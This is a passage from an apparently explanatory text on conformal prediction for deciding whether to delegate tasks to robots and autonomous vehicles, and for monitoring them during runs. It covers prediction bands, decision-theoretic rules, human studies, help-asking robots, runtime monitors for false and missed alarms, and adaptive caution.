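- **Add resources.** A reserve of 15 units raises the limit to 55, and the band then clears it, provided that the reserve doesn't change what the policy spends at each step.
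- **Change the policy.** A cheaper order of treatment might bring the upper limit below 40, but the manager can't know without calibrating a new band.
- **Shorten the task.** The limits hold at every step at once. If the upper limit is still below 40 at step 20, the manager can delegate the first 20 steps with the same guarantee. The next decision needs a band calibrated on the states that rivers have reached by step 20, and the work may be only half done.

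### What the band leaves out

Because the limits are two-sided, a violation can be good news, as when a river unexpectedly clears on its own and the run costs less than the lower limit. Violations can also be trivial. All three test runs that started from rivers full of native trees left their bands, but the band for such a river is probably so narrow and close to zero that even a small cost falls outside it.

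A violation can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a delivery is worth $5 to the owner and the robot cost $5,000. If every violation destroyed the robot, a 95% band would allow an average loss of $250 per trip. To break even, the owner would need a failure rate of about 0.1%, and guaranteeing that rate, even on average, takes about 1,000 calibration runs. So the owner needs other evidence about how bad a violation can be, such as a speed limit or a fence along the road.

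The band also covers only the behaviour that the owner measured. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe the general form of this problem in a set of templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe. An engineer who wants to claim that a system has some property usually shows that it meets a list of requirements. The engineer also has to show that those requirements are well defined, complete and valid. A band for the battery charge can support the requirement that the charge never falls below 10%, but it isn't enough to show that the robot is safe, because the robot could hit a cyclist while its charge is above 10%.

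Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend listing "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. They distinguish evidence that the claim is false from reasons why the argument for it may not hold. For the breakfast robot, a logged collision would be evidence that the claim is false. Having calibration runs only from June would be a reason why the argument may not hold, and the owner could note this next to the band.

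### A hundred delegated tasks

Suppose an owner with 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05 delegates 100 tasks in a row without selecting among them. The owner should expect about five runs to leave their bands, and the chance that none do is about 3%.

The same calibration set determines all 100 bands, so an unrepresentative set affects all of them. If the coverage were exactly 95%, the probability of ten or more violations would be 2.8%. Allowing for random variation in the calibration set raises this to 8.5%. An owner who sees ten violations therefore can't conclude that the robot has changed, although the band may well need recalibrating.

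If even one violation in 100 tasks is too many, δ has to be much smaller. Setting it to 0.0005 keeps the probability of any violation in those tasks below 5%, but requires at least 1,999 calibration runs.

### When a prediction set is enough for a decision

The delegation rule judges a task by the worst outcome in its band, which looks overcautious. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show that it is the right rule for a certain kind of decision maker. Their agent observes a situation x, takes an action a(x), and receives a utility that also depends on an unknown outcome. The agent wants a promise ν(x) such that

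P(utility ≥ ν(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

and wants the average promise to be as high as possible. In finance, the highest such promise for a single situation is called the value at risk.

Kiyani and colleagues first assume that the agent knows only a prediction set with marginal coverage 1 − δ. For δ below 0.5, the best rule against the least favourable distribution is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. If the only actions are to delegate or refuse, and refusing is worth zero, the rule is to delegate when every outcome in the set is better than refusing. This is the owner's rule, with "acceptable" defined as "better than refusing".

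They then prove that such an agent can do as well with suitably designed sets as with full knowledge of the probabilities, because the best possible policy is the same worst-case rule applied to such a set. The design depends on the utilities, since the set contains the outcomes for which the chosen action achieves the promised utility. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, estimates these sets with any predictive model and corrects them on calibration data, so the guarantee holds for a finite sample. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, they report higher utility than other conformal methods at every level of risk.

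The optimal rule only has to reach 1 − δ coverage on average, so its errors can be concentrated in the worst conditions. Suppose it snows on 5% of mornings and δ = 0.05. The highest average promise may come from promising an excellent result on every snowy morning and being wrong almost every time, because an honest promise would be lowest on those mornings. An owner probably wouldn't consider this risk-averse. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to a separate guarantee for each of several groups, which would prevent this if snowy mornings were one of the groups. The theory also assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome's distribution, so it fits the choice between delegating and refusing better than the choice between policies.

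Planning for the worst case sacrifices some performance, and the sacrifice grows with the width of the prediction set. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* applies the worst-case rule to engineering designs whose performance depends on an unknown function. It cites a bound from earlier work on finite-dimensional problems. Under certain conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss guaranteed by the worst-case decision exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most L times the diameter of the set, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the unknown quantity.

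### The case for probabilities

An operator who wants the best average result needs to know how likely the outcomes are, which a prediction set leaves out. Suppose two rivers both have a band of 15 to 55, but the first has a 2% chance of exceeding the budget of 40 and the second has a 45% chance. If a success has a value of 100 and an overrun has a value of −300, delegating has a positive expected value when the chance of an overrun is below 25%. The manager should therefore treat the first river and leave the second, but would treat neither under the worst-case rule.

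Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, make this objection in general terms. A prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more credible, so it doesn't determine what the user should do. Calibrated probabilities do, because a user with no further information can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% probability happen 20% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues agree that calibrated forecasts suit agents who maximise expected utility.

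Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible labels, which could be an argument for prediction sets. The delegation decision mostly avoids this problem because it has only two relevant outcomes, acceptable and unacceptable. An operator who can put values on success and failure is probably better served by a calibrated probability of failure than by a band. The band is more useful when those values are unclear or the operator wants to see when trouble is likely.

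Calibration also holds only on average over all tasks that receive the same forecast, and it reflects only the information available to the model. Hullman and colleagues show that trusting a calibrated probability can make decisions worse if the user knows something more relevant. For example, an owner who can see a parade blocking the path should ignore a 95% forecast of success based only on the weather and the battery charge.

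Two related methods that Kiyani and colleagues mention may suit an operator who cares about averages. Conformal predictive distributions produce a calibrated distribution instead of a set. Conformal risk control limits the expected loss instead of the probability of a miss, but it requires a known maximum loss.

### How people use prediction sets

Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use a prediction set. They might form their own judgement and then check whether the set contains it, or consider only the options in the set. Participants in a 2024 image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues reported doing both. A user may also treat every member of the set as equally likely and everything outside it as impossible. For a band, this would mean expecting a cost near the middle and ignoring the 5% chance that the cost falls outside the band. Depending on the task, such a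 user may do better or worse than one who knows only how common each outcome is.

The best evidence that conformal sets help people comes from Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. In a preregistered trial, they randomly assigned 450 paid participants to one of three tasks and to receive either no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set with the same coverage as those three answers. Each combination had 50 people. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, to identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to classify a name in a sentence. The last two columns show how much conformal sets improved accuracy, in standard deviations.

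| Task | Coverage stated to participants | Average size of the conformal set | Gain over three fixed answers | Gain over no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions | 92% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names | 98% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

All six gains were statistically significant. The conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size reflected the model's uncertainty. The trial can't fully separate the effects of these two advantages. Participants were most accurate when the set contained a single answer, and accuracy on the emotions task fell from 59.1% to 56.9% in a follow-up with larger sets. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

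Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the stated coverage suggested. In the emotion task, for example, they did so 92% of the time. Relying on the sets this much is sensible on average, but Cresswell and colleagues warn that the stated coverage may not hold for cases with large sets. They also found that the model alone was more accurate than the people it was helping on two of the three tasks.

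Earlier experiments were less informative. According to Cresswell and colleagues, a 2022 study by Babbar and colleagues used hand-picked images, which invalidates the coverage guarantee. The only comparison in a 2023 study by Straitouri and Rodriguez was between people who had to choose from the set and people who were free to ignore it.

None of this shows how well an operator would interpret a trajectory band. Cresswell and colleagues tested members of the public on classification and suggest time series for future work. Dietterich and Hostetler ran no experiments with operators, but they expect users to misread the band as a guarantee for the current starting state. Hullman and colleagues found this mistake in published research, where some authors describe conformal sets as "personalized". To test bands for delegation, researchers would have to show them to operators, let the operators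 accept or refuse tasks, and count failures among the accepted tasks.

### Robots that ask for help

Some systems use conformal prediction to decide for themselves when to ask a person for help. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a language model propose several next steps for a robot, then keeps only the steps that fall within a conformal prediction set. If one step remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

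*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies a similar idea to driving. One language model proposes candidate paths, and a second answers a multiple-choice question about which is best. A path's nonconformity score is one minus the probability that the second model gives it. If only one path remains in the conformal set, the car follows it. If several similar paths remain, the car takes the one with the lowest predicted collision risk. If the paths diverge or none remain, a person takes over. SafePath hands over to a person less often than a system that does so whenever several options remain, since choosing between nearly identical paths doesn't require a human decision. Doula and colleagues report up to 70% fewer collisions than other planners.

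Their first theorem states that the set contains at least one safe path with probability 1 − δ, assuming that the driving data contain only safe paths. Their second states that the path finally taken is safe with the same probability. Because a set with one safe path may also contain an unsafe one, the second theorem holds only if the first model proposed a safe path, similar paths are equally safe, and the person who takes over chooses safely. Doula and colleagues build equal safety into their definition of similarity, but two paths that differ by 20 centimetres may look interchangeable even though only one of them misses a cyclist.

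The bound for delegated tasks applies to these systems too. If SafePath drives alone in half of all situations and δ is 0.05, up to 10% of its unassisted decisions could be unsafe without violating the overall guarantee.

A set of plans and a trajectory band measure different kinds of uncertainty. The robot may have only one plausible route to the cafeteria and still take an hour because the path is icy. It may also be unsure which of two 20-minute routes to take. An owner could therefore use a band to decide whether to send the robot out, and let the robot ask for help with choices along the way.

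## Monitoring the task after delegation

The band an owner reads before pressing GO depends only on the starting state, so it does not change as the run develops. In Dietterich and Hostetler's tamarisk run with the repeated treatments, the cost left the band at step 6. The manager could then tell that this was one of the rare runs the error level allows for, but not how much more the treatment would cost or whether a larger budget would still help.

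A band can also become out of date while the run is still inside it. If the robot finds that a door that is often shut is open, the upper limit on its delivery time still allows for the wait. The 90% was the chance, before the run began, that it would stay inside the band. Halfway through the run, that chance may be 99% or 20%.

### The probability of reaching a target

With a band, the operator chooses a probability and the method finds the limits. In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, by Guyer and Dietterich, the operator instead chooses the limits, a target interval from y⁻ to y⁺ for the total at the final step H, and the method estimates the probability, given the current state, that the total will fall within it.

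Guyer and Dietterich intend this probability for an "autonomy contract", under which the system works on its own but must alert the user as soon as the probability of success falls below an agreed level, such as 0.99. A StarCraft commander might then send reinforcements, and a conservation manager might ask for more money. The probability is calculated on the assumption that the policy continues unchanged, so later estimates no longer apply once the user intervenes.

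If we knew F(y|x), the probability of a final total of at most y from state x, the probability that the total falls in the target interval from y⁻ to y⁺ would be F(y⁺|x) − F(y⁻|x). Quantile regression can estimate F, but without a guarantee. One idea is to invert conformalized quantile regression, the correction behind SQBOX, by finding the error level whose corrected interval matches the target.

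Guyer and Dietterich show by a counterexample that this doesn't work. The method computes a separate correction in minutes for each level, and nothing keeps the corrected limits in order. For example, a delivery might have a fitted 90% interval of 10 to 30 minutes and a fitted 80% interval of 11 to 29. If the 90% intervals are slightly too wide on the calibration runs and the 80% intervals too narrow, the corrections might be −0.4 and +0.6 minutes. Both corrected intervals then run from 10.4 to 29.6, and an owner whose target is exactly that interval can't tell whether the probability of meeting it is 80% or 90%.

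### Correcting the probability instead of the limits

Their solution keeps the estimated quantiles but corrects which ones bound the interval. The score of a calibration run is |½ − F̂(y|x)|, where F̂ is the estimate of F and y is the actual result. If s is the usual conformal quantile of these scores, the interval runs from the estimated ½ − s quantile to the estimated ½ + s quantile. For example, if the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles covers too few runs, s might be 0.47, and the method would use the 3% and 97% quantiles instead. A larger s always gives a wider interval, so two different levels can't produce the same interval.

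The rank argument again gives coverage of at least 1 − δ. Rounding the position down instead of up gives coverage of at most 1 − δ. With n calibration runs, the two coverages differ by at most 1/(n + 1).

To get the probability of a target, the system works as follows.

1. For each calibration run, compute α_i = F̂(y_i|x_i), the probability that the model gave to a result no higher than the actual one.
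2. For each end y of the target, count how many α_i lie below F̂(y|x) for the present state x. Divide by n + 1 and add 1/(2n + 2). Call the result F_cal(y).
3. Report F_cal(y⁺) − F_cal(y⁻), with a lower and an upper bound 1/(n + 1) on either side.

Suppose the model puts the ends of the target at 0.10 and 0.90, which makes the probability 80%. If 14 of 99 calibration values lie below 0.10 and 80 lie below 0.90, the calibrated probability is 0.805 − 0.145 = 66%, with bounds of 65% and 67%. These bounds allow only for rounding. The counts would also vary from one set of 99 runs to another, which alone gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

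Guyer and Dietterich prove that, for exchangeable runs without ties, the probability that F_cal at the actual result is at most β is within 1/(2n + 2) of β. About 10% of runs therefore end below the calibrated 10% point. This is an average over all runs, and they note that it may not hold for a particular state or target. Even a model that ignored the starting state, and so gave every starting state the same chance of success, would satisfy the theorem. The contract requires that about 80% of runs with a forecast of 80% succeed. The theorem doesn't imply this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

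They simulated 10,000 episodes in each of the two domains, StarCraft and tamarisk. They used 2,500 to fit quantile forests, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing, and repeated this with five random partitions. The target was the middle 80% of final totals. At each step they subtracted the reward so far from the target and predicted the rest.

| | StarCraft 2 | Tamarisk |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 80% intervals computed at the start | 80.32% | 79.89% |
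| Calibration error of the forecasts, all steps combined | 0.013 | 0.004 |

Guyer and Dietterich measured the calibration error by sorting the forecasts into 30 bins and averaging the gap between the forecast probability and the observed share of successes. The average gaps are small, at 1.3 and 0.4 percentage points. But a contract with an alert level of 0.99 allows a failure probability of only 1%, so an error of 1.3 points could matter. The average also includes many easy forecasts, because in most tamarisk episodes the total settles in fewer than five of the 50 steps. Guyer and Dietterich leave a comparison with the uncorrected forests to future work, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy comes from the conformal correction.

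Some tamarisk forecasts jumped late in the run because native trees occasionally die after the last tamarisk has gone, and replanting costs money. If the total is already close to the edge of the target, one dead tree can suddenly change the forecast.

### Checking at every step

Each forecast has a guarantee only for its own time step, and Guyer and Dietterich acknowledge that they would like a guarantee that covers all steps at once. An operator who checks throughout the run needs that joint guarantee, because the alert depends on the lowest of some 50 forecasts.

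Many alerts would be false alarms even if every forecast were exactly right. Suppose 5% of runs fail and the monitor sends an alert when the probability of failure reaches 20%. If that probability changes gradually, it reaches 20% in every run that fails, and one in five of the runs where it reaches 20% will fail. So a quarter of all runs cause an alert, and four in five of those would have succeeded without help. Raising the alert threshold to 50% would cut the alerts to one run in ten but leave less time to act.

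Forecast errors cause additional false alarms. If each of 50 checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run is 1% when the false alarms always coincide, about 40% when they are independent, and never more than 50%.

Repeated checks make missed alarms rarer because each check is another chance to detect a failing run. If each check detects a failing run 30% of the time and the checks are independent, ten checks together miss it only about 3% of the time. But repeating a check doesn't help if the camera can't detect the hazard, such as ice, and an alert is only useful if it comes early enough to prevent a crash.

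A guarantee for the whole run needs one score per run, as the band did. To limit false alarms, the owner records the lowest forecast in each successful calibration run. With 99 such runs, setting the alert level at the tenth-lowest value gives a new successful run a 10% chance of ever causing an alert. To limit missed alarms, the owner records the lowest forecast in each failed run, up to the last moment when help would still be useful. A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 failed runs, which take about 380 runs to collect if the robot fails 5% of the time. If the alert level needed to limit misses is higher than the one needed to limit false alarms, as it may be, no single level meets both limits and the owner needs better forecasts.

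*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor that limits false alarms in this way for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The monitor computes a failure score at each step, and a conformal band fitted to successful runs sets the alarm limit for that step. If the runs are exchangeable, the probability that a new successful run ever crosses its limit is at most α, but the guarantee doesn't limit missed alarms. The main results are averages over α = 15%, 20% and 25%, so the guarantee allows false alarms in up to a quarter of successful runs.

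### A false-alarm limit without calibration runs

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that limits false alarms under repeated checking without calibrating on past runs. It monitors a barrier certificate, a function B that is at least 0 in every state and at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, a run from x₀ stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). Engineers who learn B from data can't be sure that this condition holds everywhere, or that it still holds after the environment changes.

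The monitor starts with M = 1 and multiplies M at each step by 1 + λ × (change in B). It can vary the stake λ, but has to set it before each step and keep it low enough that the factor can't be negative. If the certificate is correct, M doesn't rise on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor raises the alarm when M reaches 1/α, and it can check after every step without pushing the false-alarm rate above α. For α = 0.05 the limit is 20. If λ is 8 and B rises by 0.05 at each step, every factor is 1.4 and M passes 20 after nine steps, when B has risen by 0.45, for example from 0.05 to 0.5.

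Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of an accident. There is no matching limit on missed alarms. They also tested the monitor on a vision-language-action policy, with a predefined intervention after each alarm. This reduced the number of unsafe runs, and monitoring took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### Verifying a requirement during the run

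Some requirements concern the whole path, not just the final total. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) checks requirements written in signal temporal logic, using robustness, the margin by which a run meets the requirement. At time t, a neural network predicts the rest of the trajectory from what the system has done so far.

The direct method scores each calibration run by its predicted margin minus its actual margin. If C is the conformal quantile of these scores, a new run's actual margin is at least its predicted margin minus C, with probability at least 1 − δ. The run passes the check if its predicted margin exceeds C. An operator who changes the requirement has to recompute C but doesn't have to retrain the network.

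The indirect method draws a conformal region around each predicted state and takes the worst margin that those regions allow. It can show which part of the requirement might be violated, but it relies on the Bonferroni correction, so it needs far more calibration runs.

Both methods were tested on a simulated F-16 performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The altitude had to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps (two seconds). With δ = 0.05 and 5,680 calibration runs, the direct method's bound on the margin held in 96 of 100 test runs, and no run that passed either method's check broke the requirement. The indirect method was more conservative because each of its 200 regions had an error level of 0.00025, so even with 5,680 calibration runs, every region had to extend to the largest calibration error.

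In a driving simulator, two learned controllers steered a car through a long left turn. Lindemann and colleagues had only 200 calibration runs per controller, so they used the direct method alone. They tested each controller against two requirements. In each case, the bound held in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs, and at most two of those runs passed the check and then broke the requirement.

The guarantee limits runs that pass the check and then fail to at most a share δ of all runs. If few runs pass, the failure rate among those that do can be much higher than δ, as it can among delegated tasks. The guarantee also covers only one check, at a time fixed in advance (step 230 for the aircraft). An operator who wants to check at many times could score each calibration run by the most its predicted margin exceeded the actual margin at any of those times. The resulting lower limits would hold at all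 the checks simultaneously.

### Warning a test pilot

For a pilot, a missed alarm is usually worse than a false one. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) limit the miss rate directly. Test pilots fly aircraft whose exact handling is still unknown, and they need to know when to abort a manoeuvre. In the simulated test, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each way. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

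The researchers simulate the manoeuvre with randomly drawn aircraft parameters until they have 50 unsafe flights. A linear model uses the last three observations to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. The score is the squared distance from that prediction to the nearest unsafe example, minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score indicates danger. Conformal calibration on the unsafe flights sets the alert threshold so that at most a fraction ε of flights that become unsafe get no alert at least 0.25 seconds beforehand. With 50 unsafe flights, ε can't be below 1/51, or about 2%.

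Repeated checking doesn't weaken this guarantee against misses, because an earlier alert also counts. It does increase false alarms. The guarantee doesn't limit those, so even a monitor that sounded constantly would satisfy it.

Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten datasets and tested it on 500 trajectories. The miss rate stayed below ε, and the monitor gave fewer false alarms than all but one of the alternatives. The exception compared the predicted acceleration with the known 0.5 g limit, which is possible only when someone can write the safety limit down. A warning of 0.25 seconds is also very short, since a person needs about that long to react to a signal. The owner of a delivery robot would need minutes of warning, and predictions that far ahead would be less accurate.

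### Adjusting the decisions instead

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without both the alarm and the prediction set. They adjust a number λ that controls how boldly the system acts, such as a robot's speed. After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the average loss that the operator tolerates and η is the size of the adjustment. A loss above ε makes the system more cautious, and a loss below ε makes it bolder.

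They prove that the average loss over the first t steps is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The bound requires a setting λ_safe that is cautious enough to bring the average loss down to ε or less within K steps. Summing the updates shows that the average loss exceeds ε by exactly (λ₁ − λ_{t+1})/(ηt). λ can't fall far below λ_safe, because losses there are too small to lower it further. The proof doesn't use exchangeability, so the bound holds even if pedestrians change their behaviour in response to the robot.

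In 1,000 simulations of a robot picking items off a conveyor belt, the method kept the average share of failed grasps within the 5% limit by adjusting the belt's speed. In simulated stock trading, it kept losses within their yearly limit even when the price predictions were slightly worse than no predictions at all.

A third test used a video of pedestrians filmed from above. A simulated robot had to cross the scene while keeping an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. The table gives the results for several planners, including one that keeps the robot outside prediction sets and adjusts their size during the run.

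| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Avoids adaptive prediction sets | 24.7–27.2 s | 4.6–5.2 m | 0.08–0.80 m | Yes |
| Adjusts λ, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusts λ, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | 3.6–4.0 m | 1.1–1.3 m | No |
| Always very cautious | Never arrives | 6.3 m | 2.3 m | No |

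With η = 50, the robot hit someone even though it kept an average distance of 3.3 metres, well above the target. The average stayed high because a single collision hardly changes it over a whole crossing.

The bound is also loose for short runs. With ε = 0.05, λ₁ − λ_safe = 0.5, η = 0.1 and K = 5, the extra term is 10/t. After 1,000 steps the average loss can be at most 6%, but after 50 steps it can be 25%, which allows total loss at 12 of the 50 steps. Applying the method to whole deliveries instead of steps doesn't help the owner of a single robot either. An average loss of 5% over 1,000 deliveries allows total loss on 50 of them, and the system becomes more cautious only after a loss has occurred. That is unacceptable for a robot crossing a road, but tolerable for dropped items on a conveyor belt, where each failure does little harm and the next item arrives at once.

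Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that applies to a single run. Before the run, the owner sets λ to the boldest value at which the average loss on n calibration runs is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. If a run's loss is 1 when the robot hits someone and 0 otherwise, the probability that the robot hits someone in the next run is at most ε. For ε = 0.05, this takes at least 19 calibration runs. The runs must again be exchangeable, and a bolder setting must never reduce the loss. The owner must also know how each calibration run would have gone at every other setting, which in practice requires a simulator.
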